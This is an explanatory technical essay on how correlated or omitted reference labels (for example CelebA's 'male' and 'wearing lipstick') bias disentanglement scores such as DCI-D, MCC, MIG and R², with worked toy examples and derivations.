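# How the choice of reference labels biases the evaluation of learned features

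## What a feature score measures and what it is measured against

A neural network turns each image or sentence it receives into a long list of numbers. Researchers want to know whether single numbers in the list, or simple combinations of them, correspond to attributes that people can name, such as the size of an object or the tense of a verb. The usual test compares these learned features with a chosen set of labelled attributes, called reference labels, and gives a score, normally between 0 and 1. The score depends on the choice of reference labels as well as on the network.

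Suppose that, on photographs of faces, one feature of a network rises when the person wears lipstick and falls when the person is a man. If the list of reference labels includes "male" but not "wearing lipstick", the feature looks like a clean gender detector because it predicts only one label. Adding "wearing lipstick" to the list shows that the feature mixes two attributes, although its values on the photographs have not changed.

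Both labels come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, found a correlation of −0.789 between them across its 202,599 images. The correlation is strong but imperfect. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) reports that classifiers gave "male" and "wearing lipstick" opposite values in 93.33 percent of 170,000 generated faces. The remaining faces, about one in fifteen, were labeled either male with lipstick or female without it, and on these a gender detector and a lipstick detector would disagree.

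### Features and what it means to disentangle them

The list of numbers is the network's representation of its input, and each number is an activation. A feature can be any learned unit that someone wants to evaluate. The simplest is one dimension of the representation, or one number in the list. Another is the direction that a probe finds. A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a labelled attribute from the activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations, and the weights define a direction.

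Single activations often have several meanings, which is why many researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). As Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, an SAE has an encoder that maps the activations to a longer list of units and a decoder that rebuilds the activations from those units. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pushes most units to zero, so only a few units are active for each input. Unlike a probe, which is trained to detect a given label, an SAE is trained without labels, so the evaluator has to search the reference labels for one that describes each unit.

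*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) notes that the field has no single accepted definition of disentanglement. The shared intuition is that a change in one factor of variation (an attribute that varied when the data were generated, such as object size) should change one feature. An entangled feature responds to two or more attributes that can vary separately. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter version, which requires the features to equal the true factors except for their order and scale.

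Either way, the definition needs a list of factors, and the data alone do not supply one. Suppose two independent, normally distributed quantities *a* and *b* with the same spread generate the data. Then (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 are also independent and normally distributed with that spread, and could have generated the same data. Features that separate *a* from *b* are entangled relative to the sum and the difference. Locatello and colleagues proved more generally that for any two or more independent factors with a joint density, infinitely many alternative sets have the same distribution but mix all of the original factors. They used the theorem to show that learning disentangled features without labels is impossible without assumptions about the model and the data. The theorem also matters for evaluation, because a representation that is disentangled relative to one list can be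 entangled relative to another. There can still be good reasons to prefer one list, such as an interest in lipstick, but they come from outside the data.

### From a list of labels to one number

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, set out a procedure that many later evaluations follow in some form:

1. Choose the reference labels.
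2. Choose the data on which to compare features with labels.
3. Build a table with a row for each feature and a column for each label, where each entry gives the strength of the link between the two.
4. Reduce the table to one number.

The evaluator explicitly chooses the labels in step 1, but this choice also affects the other steps. The data in step 2 determine how often two labels occur together. In step 3, an attribute without a label gets no column, and in step 4, the averages include only the chosen labels.

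Even with synthetic images, the reference labels depend on a choice, because a programmer decides which inputs the drawing program takes. Eastwood and Williams used images of a teapot drawn from five inputs: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. The programmer could also have specified the colour by hue, saturation and brightness. A network with a single feature for brightness would score well against those labels but look entangled against red, green and blue. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of the scores, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) call the selection of factors "application-specific" and leave it out of scope.

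Four families of scores recur in this literature. Write *m* for the number of features and *K* for the number of labels.

**DCI** stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. For each label *j*, the evaluator trains a regressor to predict the label from all the features and extracts the importance $R_{ij}$ of feature *i*. In a linear regression this is the absolute size of the weight. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it reflects how much the trees rely on the feature. The disentanglement of feature *i* is

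$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{ik}}.$$

It equals 1 if the feature matters for a single label and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score, DCI-D, averages the $D_i$ and gives each feature a weight equal to its share of the total importance. Features that predict nothing on the list therefore drop out, and a feature that perfectly encodes an unlisted attribute gets the same treatment as a dead one. Completeness applies the same formula down a column:

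$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \tilde P_{ij}\log_m \tilde P_{ij}, \qquad \tilde P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{kj}}.$$

Completeness equals 1 if a single feature is enough to predict the label. Informativeness is the accuracy of the regressors, which Eastwood and Williams report as prediction error.

**MCC**, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each label $y_j$ with a feature of its own and averages the absolute correlations under the best pairing π:

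$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{K}\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left|\mathrm{Corr}(y_j, f_{\pi(j)})\right|.$$

Mueller and colleagues describe a looser version, which takes the best feature for each label and does not forbid two labels from sharing one.

**MIG**, the mutual information gap, rests on the mutual information *I*, the amount that a feature tells about a label, and on the entropy *H*, the label's total uncertainty. For label *j* it is

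$$\mathrm{MIG}_j = \frac{I(y_j; f_{*}) - I(y_j; f_{\circ})}{H(y_j)},$$

where $f_*$ is the most informative feature for that label and $f_\circ$ the runner-up. The reported score averages over labels.

**R²** is the share of a label's variance that a probe explains using all the features together:

$$R^2_j = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_{jt} - \hat y_{jt})^2}{\sum_t (y_{jt} - \bar y_j)^2}.$$

Here *t* indexes the test examples, $\hat y_{jt}$ is the probe's prediction, and $\bar y_j$ is the label's mean. This score is also an average over labels.

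A toy example shows how differently these scores behave. It has three labels, "male", "wearing lipstick" and "eyeglasses", each +1 or −1, and a decorrelated test set, where the labels vary independently and all eight combinations occur equally often. The network has three features: lipstick minus male, lipstick plus male, and eyeglasses. Because these features are uncorrelated, the weights of an ordinary linear regression on standardised values have the same magnitudes as the correlations, so one table can be used for both DCI and MCC.

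| Feature | Male | Wearing lipstick | Eyeglasses | Disentanglement $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick − male | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Lipstick + male | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Eyeglasses | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Completeness $C_j$ | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 | |

The weighted average of the last column gives a DCI-D of 0.53, and the plain average of the bottom row gives a completeness of 0.58. MCC is (0.71 + 0.71 + 1)/3, or 0.80. For MIG, each of the two mixed features carries half a bit of information about "male", so the gap for that label is zero. The gap for "wearing lipstick" is also zero, and the average over the three labels is 0.33. R² is 1 because adding or subtracting the two mixed features recovers both labels exactly. The same set of features therefore scores between 0.33 and 1, depending on the metric. Removing "wearing lipstick" from the list of labels leaves a single non-zero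 entry in every row, which raises DCI-D from 0.53 to 1.

### Rows and columns

These disagreements arise mostly because the scores compare different entries in the table. DCI-D compares one feature's importance across labels, which form a row, while completeness and MIG compare features for one label, which form a column. An entangled feature has two large entries in its row, so DCI-D can detect it directly if both labels have columns in the table.

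MIG can fail to detect that a feature mixes two labels. For example, a feature might have four values, one for each combination of gender and lipstick, in a network where no other feature carries information about either. The best feature for "male" then carries all the information about that label and the second-best carries none, so the gap is 1. The gap for "wearing lipstick" is also 1, so both labels get the maximum score from the same mixed feature. Carbonneau and colleagues point out this weakness and describe a companion score, MIG-sup, which is the feature's normalised information about its best label minus that about its second-best. In this example, MIG-sup would be zero.

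MCC uses one cell per label and ignores the rest of the row. In the toy table, the first feature's 0.71 with lipstick does not lower the score for its match with "male". Under the looser version, deleting the second feature would not change the score. R² doesn't examine individual features, so any invertible linear transformation of the features leaves it unchanged. It can therefore show whether the information is present, but not which feature holds it.

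A DCI-D score depends on the regressor as well as the labels, so it is hard to compare with other scores unless the regressor is reported. On the teapot images, Eastwood and Williams scored the features of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, at 0.67 for disentanglement with a linear regressor and 0.86 with a random forest. Features from principal components analysis, a classical linear method, scored 0.29 and 0.50, respectively.

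Neighbouring fields tend to use different scores. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, two theory-focused branches of representation learning. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI, and none used MIG. Work on disentangling images uses DCI-D more often. For example, *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports it on three standard image datasets.

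### Datasets with independent labels and datasets without

In the classic datasets, researchers control every attribute. dSprites has 737,280 images of a white shape on a black background. *NashAE* (Yeats, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists its factors as three shapes, six sizes, forty orientations, and 32 positions along each axis. Every combination appears exactly once, so no factor helps to predict another. Shapes3D shows a coloured solid in a room. MPI3D shows an object on a robot arm and has seven factors: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour, and the arm's position on two axes. In all three datasets, the factors are sampled independently and also serve as the reference labels.

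In CelebA, by contrast, nobody set the attributes independently, so they occur together as they do in pictures of celebrities. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), which introduced the labels, reports more than eight million of them, or 40 yes-or-no attributes per photograph. Besides the link between "male" and lipstick, Park and He found correlations of 0.802 between lipstick and heavy makeup and −0.667 between "male" and heavy makeup. Some pairs have almost no counterexamples. According to *SwordBench* (2026), 99.96 percent of the faces labeled "mustache" are also labeled "male", and for neckties the figure is 99.76 percent. About 4 percent of the photographs show a mustache, so an evaluator has only about three faces for distinguishing a mustache feature from a feature for men with mustaches.

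The labels are also judgements. Park and He stress that "male" in CelebA records how somebody classified a face from its appearance, and that the documentation has little information about who the annotators were or how they settled doubtful cases. An annotator who took makeup as a cue for gender would have built part of the correlation between makeup and gender into the labels. We can't tell from the documentation how often this happened.

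Correlations like these can cause false positives, where entangled or uninformative features score high, and false negatives, where features that separate the attributes correctly score low. Joshi and colleagues show that correlated labels can push MCC towards false positives and DCI-D towards false negatives. To study such effects in language models, Mueller and colleagues built a dataset that falls between dSprites and CelebA. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar, labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), and then repeated selected sentences to control the correlation between two labels.

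Some evaluations on CelebA exclude attributes that other attributes help predict. Yeats and colleagues score features with the Total AUROC Difference (TAD), which takes the gap between the best and second-best single-feature detectors for each label and sums these gaps over the labels that some feature detects well. To limit the score to independent attributes, they exclude any attribute whose entropy falls by more than 20 percent once another single attribute is known. This rule removes "male", "wearing lipstick" and "wearing earrings". *From Core to Detail* (2026) applies the same threshold. The rule is reasonable because a gap computed one label at a time means little for a label that other labels predict, but it also means that the score doesn't measure how features treat gender and lipstick. The best model in the NashAE experiments scored 0.543, summed over only five of CelebA's 40 attributes.

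## How correlated labels raise some scores and lower others

Yeats and colleagues excluded "male" and "wearing lipstick" from the list, which avoids the problem of correlated labels but does not show how large it is. An evaluator can measure the effect on the score by keeping the features fixed and varying only the correlation between the labels. Retraining a network on correlated data does not isolate this effect, because the features may change too. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), DCI fell from 0.84 on independent Shapes3D factors to about 0.80 on correlated ones, but the two scores come from networks trained on different data. The same problem applies to the SAEs that Mueller and colleagues trained on correlated sentences.

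### Experiments with constructed features

Joshi and colleagues kept the features fixed by computing them directly from the factors instead of training a network. They drew the factors from a normal distribution in which every pair had the same correlation. In one condition, each feature was a rescaled copy of a single factor. In the other, a random matrix mixed all the factors into every feature without losing any information. Most runs used five factors and 1,000 samples, and the scores are averages over five random seeds. For DCI-D and R², they trained the regressors on 80 percent of the samples and scored them on the rest.

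This design makes the cause of any change clear, but it includes no learned encoders and no discrete factors, while every CelebA label is a yes-or-no judgement. Giving all pairs the same correlation also rules out strongly negative values, because ten variables cannot all have pairwise correlations below about −0.11. Labels that are exact functions of other labels are a separate problem.

Two yes-or-no labels are enough to work through most of the effects by hand. Code them as +1 and −1, let each value occur half the time, and let the labels agree on 89 percent of the examples. Their correlation *r* is then 0.89 − 0.11, or 0.78. That is about as strong as the link between lipstick and gender in CelebA, where the sign depends only on whether the label is "male" or "female". The table compares three pairs of features:

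- **Separate:** a copy of each label, $y_1$ and $y_2$.
- **Half-mixed:** $y_1 + \tfrac12 y_2$ and $y_2 + \tfrac12 y_1$.
- **Sum and difference:** $y_1 + y_2$ and $y_1 - y_2$.

"Shared MCC" is the looser version of MCC, in which both labels may use the same feature. DCI-D uses linear regression.

| Features | *r* | MCC | Shared MCC | MIG | DCI-D | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
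| Separate | 0.78 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Half-mixed | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Half-mixed | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Sum and difference | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum and difference | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0 | 1 |

Only the separate pair is disentangled. With independent labels, it ranks clearly first on every score except R². At a label correlation of 0.78, the half-mixed pair scores only 0.02 lower than the separate pair on MCC, and the sum and difference score higher than it on MIG.

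### MCC: mixed features look cleaner

Take two labels with variance 1 and correlation *r*, and a feature *f* that is their sum. The covariance of *f* with $y_1$ is 1 + *r*, and the variance of *f* is 2 + 2*r*. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$\mathrm{Corr}(y_1, f) = \frac{1+r}{\sqrt{2+2r}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}.$$

The feature's correlation with $y_1$ is 0.71 when the labels are independent and 0.94 when they are correlated at *r* = 0.78. Its correlation with $y_2$ is the same in each case, so with correlated labels the feature looks like a good detector of either one, although it mixes them as much as before.

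The rise is steeper with more labels. If a feature is the sum of *d* labels and every pair has correlation *r*, its correlation with each label is $\sqrt{(1+(d-1)r)/d}$. For ten labels, this correlation rises from 0.32 at *r* = 0 to 0.90 at *r* = 0.78. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, the bias also grew with the number of factors, and mixed features reached an MCC as high as 0.97.

Most real features would mix labels unequally. Joshi and colleagues therefore analysed the pair $y_1 + \varepsilon y_2$ and $\varepsilon y_1 + y_2$, where ε lies between 0 and 1 and sets the amount of mixing. The correlation *c* of each feature with its main label, and the slope of *c* as the label correlation changes, are

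$$c(r) = \frac{1+\varepsilon r}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon r}}, \qquad c'(r) = \frac{\varepsilon^2(\varepsilon + r)}{(1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon r)^{3/2}}.$$

The slope is negative below *r* = −ε and positive above it, so the score *c* has its minimum, $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$, at *r* = −ε and rises towards 1 as *r* approaches +1 or −1. For the half-mixed pair, the minimum is 0.87 at *r* = −0.5. Compared with independent labels, any positive correlation inflates the score, while a mildly negative one lowers it.

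At the minimum, *r* = −ε, the covariance of the first feature with $y_2$ is *r* + ε = 0. The feature contains $y_2$ by construction, but the negative correlation between the labels exactly cancels the contribution of $y_2$ to this covariance. An evaluator who checked for mixing by looking at the feature's correlations with the labels would therefore not detect $y_2$.

Joshi and colleagues state as a general proposition that MCC approaches 1 for entangled features as *r* approaches −1 or +1, but features whose parts cancel are an exception. In their own example, two features both equal $y_1 + y_2$. As *r* approaches −1, this sum approaches 0, and so does its correlation with each label. (MCC falls only to 0.33 because the example also has a third, independent factor with a perfect copy.) The difference $y_1 - y_2$ cancels in the same way as *r* approaches +1. This is why MCC in the table falls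 from 0.71 to 0.64 for the sum and difference, since one label must be matched with the difference, and their correlation is only 0.33. Shared MCC rises to 0.94 because both labels can be matched with the sum. Exact cancellation should be rare in practice, but the example shows that the matching rule can determine whether correlation between labels raises or lowers the score.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) warned earlier, in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, that MCC can't detect mixing when factors influence one another. They wrote that it would reach 1 for two linearly mixed factors. That overstates the problem, since by the formula above the score stays below 1 unless the factors are perfectly correlated. Still, noise in a real experiment can easily hide the difference between 0.98 and 1.

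### MIG: separate features lose points

When labels are correlated, information about one label can be spread over several features without entanglement. A feature that encodes lipstick perfectly also carries information about gender, because lipstick itself does. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), which introduced MIG, justified subtracting the information carried by the second most informative feature by arguing that such a spread indicates entanglement.

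For the separate pair, the best feature carries all the information about $y_1$, and the runner-up carries as much as $y_2$ does. The score is therefore

$$\mathrm{MIG}_1 = \frac{H(y_1) - I(y_1; y_2)}{H(y_1)} = \frac{H(y_1 \mid y_2)}{H(y_1)},$$

where $H(y_1 \mid y_2)$ is the uncertainty about $y_1$ that remains once $y_2$ is known. A balanced yes-or-no label has an entropy of 1 bit. If the labels agree 89 percent of the time, the remaining uncertainty is

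$$-0.89\log_2 0.89 - 0.11\log_2 0.11 \approx 0.50 \text{ bits}.$$

The labels share 0.50 bits of information, so a perfect representation gets a MIG of 0.50. If the labels agreed 95 percent of the time, its MIG would be 0.29.

In the experiments of Joshi and colleagues with five or more factors, the MIG of perfectly separate features fell from about 0.8 with independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99. Even with independent factors, the score was below the value of 1 that the formula gives. Estimation matters here, because computing the score this way requires sorting continuous values into bins. Locatello and colleagues, for instance, used 10,000 points and 20 bins.

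The ceiling also depends on the number of bins. Two normally distributed labels with a correlation of 0.78 share about 0.68 bits of information, and binning cannot increase that. A label spread evenly over 20 bins has an entropy of 4.3 bits, so the ceiling is at least 0.84, compared with 0.50 for the yes-or-no labels. A MIG of 0.5 could therefore be the highest possible score on one dataset and mediocre on another with the same correlation.

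This ceiling applies only to features that encode the two labels separately. Mixed features can exceed it, as the sum and difference do in the table. The sum is +2 or −2 when the labels agree, which determines both, and 0 when they disagree, which gives no information about either one. It carries 0.89 bits about each label. The difference is informative only when the labels disagree, so it carries 0.11 bits, and the gap is 0.78. For balanced yes-or-no labels with a positive correlation, this gap always equals *r*. As *r* goes from 0 to 1, the mixed pair's score rises from 0 to 1 while the separate pair's falls from 1 to 0. The scores are equal at about *r* = 0.66. Above that point, the mixed pair has the higher MIG, so an evaluator who chooses by MIG picks the wrong representation.

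### Adjusting MIG for the correlation

Watcharasupat and Lerch (2021), in *Evaluation of Latent Space Disentanglement in the Presence of Interdependent Attributes*, proposed to divide by the attainable gap. Their score, the dependency-aware mutual information gap (DMIG), is for networks whose training assigns a feature $f_i$ to each label $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{DMIG}_i = \frac{I(y_i; f_i) - I(y_i; f_j)}{H(y_i \mid y_j)}.$$

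Here $f_j$ is the most informative of the other features and $y_j$ is its assigned label. If $f_j$ has no assigned label, the denominator is $H(y_i)$, as in ordinary MIG. The separate pair now scores 0.50/0.50 = 1 at a correlation of 0.78.

They tested DMIG on NSynth, a collection of four-second recordings of musical notes. They trained a variational autoencoder with 512 features and a training term that tied one feature to the sound's brightness and another to its depth. Both attributes depend heavily on how the sound's energy is spread over the frequencies, so they are strongly correlated. Rank correlations between the attributes and their features showed that the network had learned both, yet MIG stayed around 0.01. DMIG was far higher, and most of the rapid improvement in rank correlation came before DMIG reached 1.

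DMIG did not stop at 1, however. Watcharasupat and Lerch put this down partly to the entropy of continuous variables, which, unlike that of discrete ones, can be negative, and partly to errors in estimating it. Latte, a software library that implements the score, has an option for discrete attributes, which avoids negative entropies. But even yes-or-no labels can push DMIG above 1. Suppose one feature copies $y_1$ and the other, assigned to $y_2$, is pure noise. The gap for $y_1$ is a full bit and the denominator is still 0.50, so DMIG is 2. The network gets a higher score on one attribute because it failed to learn the other. (The score for $y_2$ is −1, so someone who looks at the labels one by one would notice.)

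The adjustment also does little to correct the wrong ranking. For a given pair of labels, DMIG is MIG divided by a constant, and in the music test the two scores lay almost on a straight line. Dividing by 0.50 raises the score of the separate pair from 0.50 to 1 and that of the sum and difference from 0.78 to 1.56. If each label has a feature assigned in advance, the mistake is visible because one of the two labels gets −1.56. If the evaluator takes the best feature for each label, both labels get 1.56 and the sum and difference still score higher than the separate pair.

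A row-wise score works better in this example. Latte includes one similar to MIG-sup. It takes the gap between the information a feature carries about its best label and about its second-best, then divides that gap by the uncertainty that remains about the best label once the second-best is known. The sum carries 0.89 bits about each label and the difference carries 0.11 bits about each, so both get 0. Both separate features get (1 − 0.50)/0.50, or 1.

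### DCI-D: stable with one regressor and not with another

The DCI-D values in the table do not change with the correlation because linear regression recovers a label from the half-mixed pair by a fixed formula, $y_1 = \tfrac43 f_1 - \tfrac23 f_2$. The correlation changes how often each combination of values occurs, but the weights stay in the ratio of two to one. In the experiments, Joshi and colleagues also found that DCI-D changed less with correlation than MCC did and showed a larger gap between the scores of separate and mixed features.

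A weakness of DCI-D is that it falls very fast as features become mixed. With two labels, adding a tenth of the other label to each feature lowers DCI-D from 1 to 0.56, and adding half lowers it to 0.08. Joshi and colleagues set the amount of mixing by how unevenly their matrix stretched the factors. This is an imperfect way to control mixing, since a pure rotation can mix all the factors without stretching any. With ten factors, DCI-D was close to zero at every setting above the lowest, which makes a complete but mixed representation hard to tell from a useless one.

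They count these low scores as false negatives because a linear map could still recover every factor. That seems too harsh on DCI-D if the question is whether single features separate the attributes, since these features don't. The real problem is that DCI-D can hardly distinguish moderate mixing from severe mixing.

Separate features can also get a low DCI-D, depending on the regressor. Some random forests look at one randomly chosen feature at each split, which is a common default when there are only two features. Half of the trees that predict $y_1$ then start with the copy of $y_2$. At *r* = 0.78, this first split removes 61 percent (the square of 0.78) of the uncertainty that the trees measure, and the copy of $y_1$ removes the rest. Across the forest, the wrong feature gets 30 percent of the importance, and DCI-D drops from 1 to 0.11 for a perfect representation. A forest that compares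 both features at every split would start with the right one and give a DCI-D of 1. Joshi and colleagues report that DCI-D with tree-based regressors was sensitive to the sign of the correlation, especially with few factors. Evaluators who use correlated labels therefore need to report the regressor's settings as well as its type.

### R²: stable but unable to detect mixing

R² is 1 everywhere in the table because both labels can be recovered from each of the three pairs of features. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² over MCC and DCI-D when factors are correlated. It is stable because linear mixing of the features doesn't change it, but for the same reason it can't show whether the features are separate.

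R² is therefore more useful alongside a score that responds to mixing. For example, *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports R² with MCC and DCI. A high R² with a low DCI-D suggests that the information is present but mixed. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) uses MCC and R², a combination that is less informative when factors are correlated. Mixed features can then score high on R² because they keep all the information, and on MCC because of the correlation.

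R² is also stable only if the features retain all the information about the labels. If a network encodes $y_1$ and ignores $y_2$, a probe can still use the correlation between them to predict $y_2$, explaining *r*² of its variance. At *r* = 0.78, the probe explains 61 percent of the variance in $y_2$, and the average R² over the two labels rises from 0.50 to 0.80. Joshi and colleagues saw this inflation when they removed features from their constructed representations.

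Correlation between labels is even more misleading when an evaluation computes R² from one feature at a time to see which labels it encodes. Yao and colleagues simulated three causally related factors and trained a network to produce a feature for the first one only. The feature explained 99.8 percent of the variance of its own factor, but also 75 and 80 percent of the variance of the other two. When they deliberately mixed the other two factors into the feature, its R² with them fell to 54 and 66 percent, so these scores make the mixed feature look less contaminated than the original.

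Their alternative is to ask whether a feature still carries information about a label once all the other labels are known. A clean lipstick feature helps predict gender, but it adds nothing once you know who is wearing lipstick. Yao and colleagues test this statistically for every feature and label and count the results that differ from the expected pattern. Over 50 simulated datasets, the clean feature averaged 0.12 errors and the contaminated one averaged 2.00, the maximum for two unwanted factors. The method needs labels for the other attributes and enough examples in which the labels disagree. Joshi and colleagues found that it gave no result on very small samples and needed about 500 examples to be trustworthy.

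### Whether a score should ignore the correlation

Joshi and colleagues require a score to depend on the features and not on the correlation between the labels. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, agree for perfectly separate features, which should always score 1, but argue that the score for mixed features should rise with the correlation. In their fruit example, a shape feature that also responds to colour does little harm when nearly everything banana-shaped is yellow, because the colour mostly repeats what the shape already shows.

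Which view is right depends on how the feature will be used. As a detector on data like the test data, the sum of two labels tracks each of them with a correlation of 0.94. But the high score is misleading if someone wants to change one attribute without changing the other, or to use the feature on data where the correlation is weaker. For example, the feature may fail on a man wearing lipstick, and the score would not reveal this. For such uses, a score should not rise with the correlation between the labels, and a decorrelated test set is one way to prevent that.

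Almudévar and Ortega also tested discrete factors, which Joshi and colleagues left out. They constructed four factors with five levels each, drew 5,000 samples, and varied how strongly the factors depended on each other and how much the features mixed them. At the highest dependence, MIG and three other common scores never reached their maximum, even for perfectly separate features. But by their formula the four factors are identical in that setting, so there is nothing to separate and the test is not fair. DCI-D barely changed with dependence, but it stayed below 1 even for separate features and independent factors.

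Almudévar and Ortega propose two scores. Minimality is the share of a feature's information that concerns its best label, and sufficiency is the share of a label's information that its best feature carries. Both are 1 for separate features, however correlated the labels are. For the sum and difference of the yes-or-no labels, sufficiency rises from 0.50 with independent labels to 0.89 at *r* = 0.78. Almudévar and Ortega want a score to rise in this way, but the same inflation makes MCC unreliable as a test of separation. Minimality rises much less, from 0.33 to 0.41.

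The same study also tested trained networks. For each of dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D, Almudévar and Ortega trained 36 encoders and compared how different scores ranked them as the factors became more dependent. One comparison was with how accurately a classifier trained on 1,000 samples could predict a factor from a single feature. Most scores agreed fairly well with this accuracy when the factors were independent, but as dependence increased, agreement dropped sharply for every score except sufficiency. Sufficiency has an advantage in this comparison because it measures how much information one feature gives about one label, which is nearly what the classifier's accuracy measures. The drop for the other scores is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that the problem is not confined to constructed features.

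## How leaving labels out, or averaging over many, hides mixed features

Correlated labels change a score even when the list of labels stays the same. The list can also be too short, and for real photographs it always is. Gabbay, Cohen and Hoshen (2021), in *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words*, argue that attributes such as age, gender and hair colour are far from a complete description of a face. The networks in *From Core to Detail*, trained on CelebA without labels, learned up to 150 features that reappeared in repeated training runs. The learned features included head pose and eye gaze, which are not among CelebA's 40 labels.

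If the evaluator leaves out a factor's label, the table has no column for that factor, and a feature that mixes it with another can appear to encode only the other one. If the network instead fails to encode the factor, the table has a column for it, but no feature predicts the label. A network that fails to encode most of the factors can still get a perfect DCI-D.

### Labels missing from the list

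Take a feature that matters equally for predicting two labels, A and B, and is useless for all the others. Half of its importance goes to each label, so with *K* labels on the list its disentanglement is

$$D = 1 + 2\cdot\tfrac12\log_K\tfrac12 = 1 - \log_K 2.$$

With four labels, the feature's *D* is 0.5. Without changing the feature, the evaluator can raise *D* to 1 by dropping B, which leaves all of the feature's importance on A, or to 0.81 by keeping B and adding 36 unrelated labels.

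The score rises to 0.81 because DCI-D uses a logarithm with base *K*, the number of labels. This compares each feature with the worst possible one, which would serve all *K* labels equally. CelebA has 40 labels, so a feature that mixes two attributes looks fairly clean by comparison, and an even mixture of two would score 0.81. Raising *K* to the power 1 − *D* removes this effect and gives the number of labels that a feature would have to serve equally to get its score. That number is 2 for both the four-label and the 40-label list.

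Real regressors also assign a little importance to useless features, which lowers scores. Suppose each of a network's 40 features receives 1 percent of the importance for every label unrelated to it. On a list of 40 labels, a clean feature scores 0.43 and an even mixture of two scores 0.33. Both scores look bad, and the long list still hides the mixing, because the gap between clean and mixed is only 0.10, down from 0.19 when useless features receive no importance.

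Scores other than DCI-D can help reveal that a label is missing. In the toy example with the features "lipstick minus male", "lipstick plus male" and "eyeglasses", removing the label "wearing lipstick" raises DCI-D from 0.53 to 1. Completeness rises only from 0.58 to 0.68, and MIG from 0.33 to 0.50, because two features still share the information about "male".

That warning depends on the second mixed feature. Suppose instead that the network has the four-valued feature described earlier, with one value for each combination of gender and lipstick, and no other feature for either label. A decision tree can predict "male" from it without error. If the label list omits "wearing lipstick", DCI-D computed with a decision tree is 1, as are completeness, informativeness and MIG. A clean gender detector would produce the same table, so no score computed from that table can distinguish the two.

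### A clean feature can get the same low score

A feature that isn't mixed can also score low on the longer list. Suppose a feature copies only A, and B is a near-duplicate of A. If the network has no separate feature for B, the regressor for B relies on the feature that copies A, since it is the best predictor available. The feature's importance is again split evenly between A and B, so *D* is again 0.5 with four labels.

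| Feature | Labels on the list | *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Mixes A and B equally | A, B and two others | 0.5 |
| Mixes A and B equally | A and two others | 1 |
| Mixes A and B equally | A, B and 38 others | 0.81 |
| Copies A; B is a near-duplicate | A, B and two others | 0.5 |
| Copies A; B is a near-duplicate | A and two others | 1 |

The labels don't even have to be near-duplicates. With a correlation of 0.78 and linear regression on standardised values, the copy of A has an importance of 1 for A and 0.78 for B, which gives a *D* of 0.51. (If the network also had a clean feature for B, linear regression would use that one, and *D* would be 1.)

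Dropping B therefore raises the score to 1 in both cases. For the copy of A, this corrects a false negative, but for the mixture it creates a false positive. An evaluator who sees only the table of importances can't tell which has happened.

The examples on which A and B disagree can show whether a feature copies A or mixes the two labels. If the labels agree on 89 percent of 1,000 test images, they disagree on 110. On those images, a copy of A still follows A, while the sum of the two labels stays at zero because they cancel. More generally, the evaluator can hold A fixed and check whether the feature still changes with B, as the conditional test of Yao and colleagues does statistically. An evaluator who leaves B out of the score should therefore still keep the annotations for B.

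If labels A and B agree on 99 percent of the 1,000 images, only the other ten help show whether a feature mixes them, and a few annotation errors could decide the result. The evaluator then needs new examples in which only B changes. These are easy to make with a drawing program, but for photographs the evaluator must search for rare cases or use an image editor, which may change A along with B. If two labels agree by definition, no such example can exist, and it makes no sense to ask whether the feature mixes them.

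Gabbay and colleagues show what evidence from outside the table can look like. Their method gives each chosen attribute its own feature and puts everything else about the image into a residual code. On Shapes3D it reached a DCI-D of 1.00, but only for the chosen attributes. They therefore also trained linear classifiers to predict each attribute from the residual code, and found that it leaked much less about the chosen attributes than the codes of competing methods did. This tests for leakage in one direction. To find out whether a hair-colour feature also responds to lighting, for instance, an evaluator would need labels for lighting. (The choice of control concepts in work on removing or steering concepts raises the same problem.)

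### Dropping correlated attributes from CelebA

Some researchers leave correlated labels out on purpose. Yeats and colleagues, for example, use a 20 percent entropy rule to drop "male" and "wearing lipstick" so that their score, TAD, covers only independent attributes.

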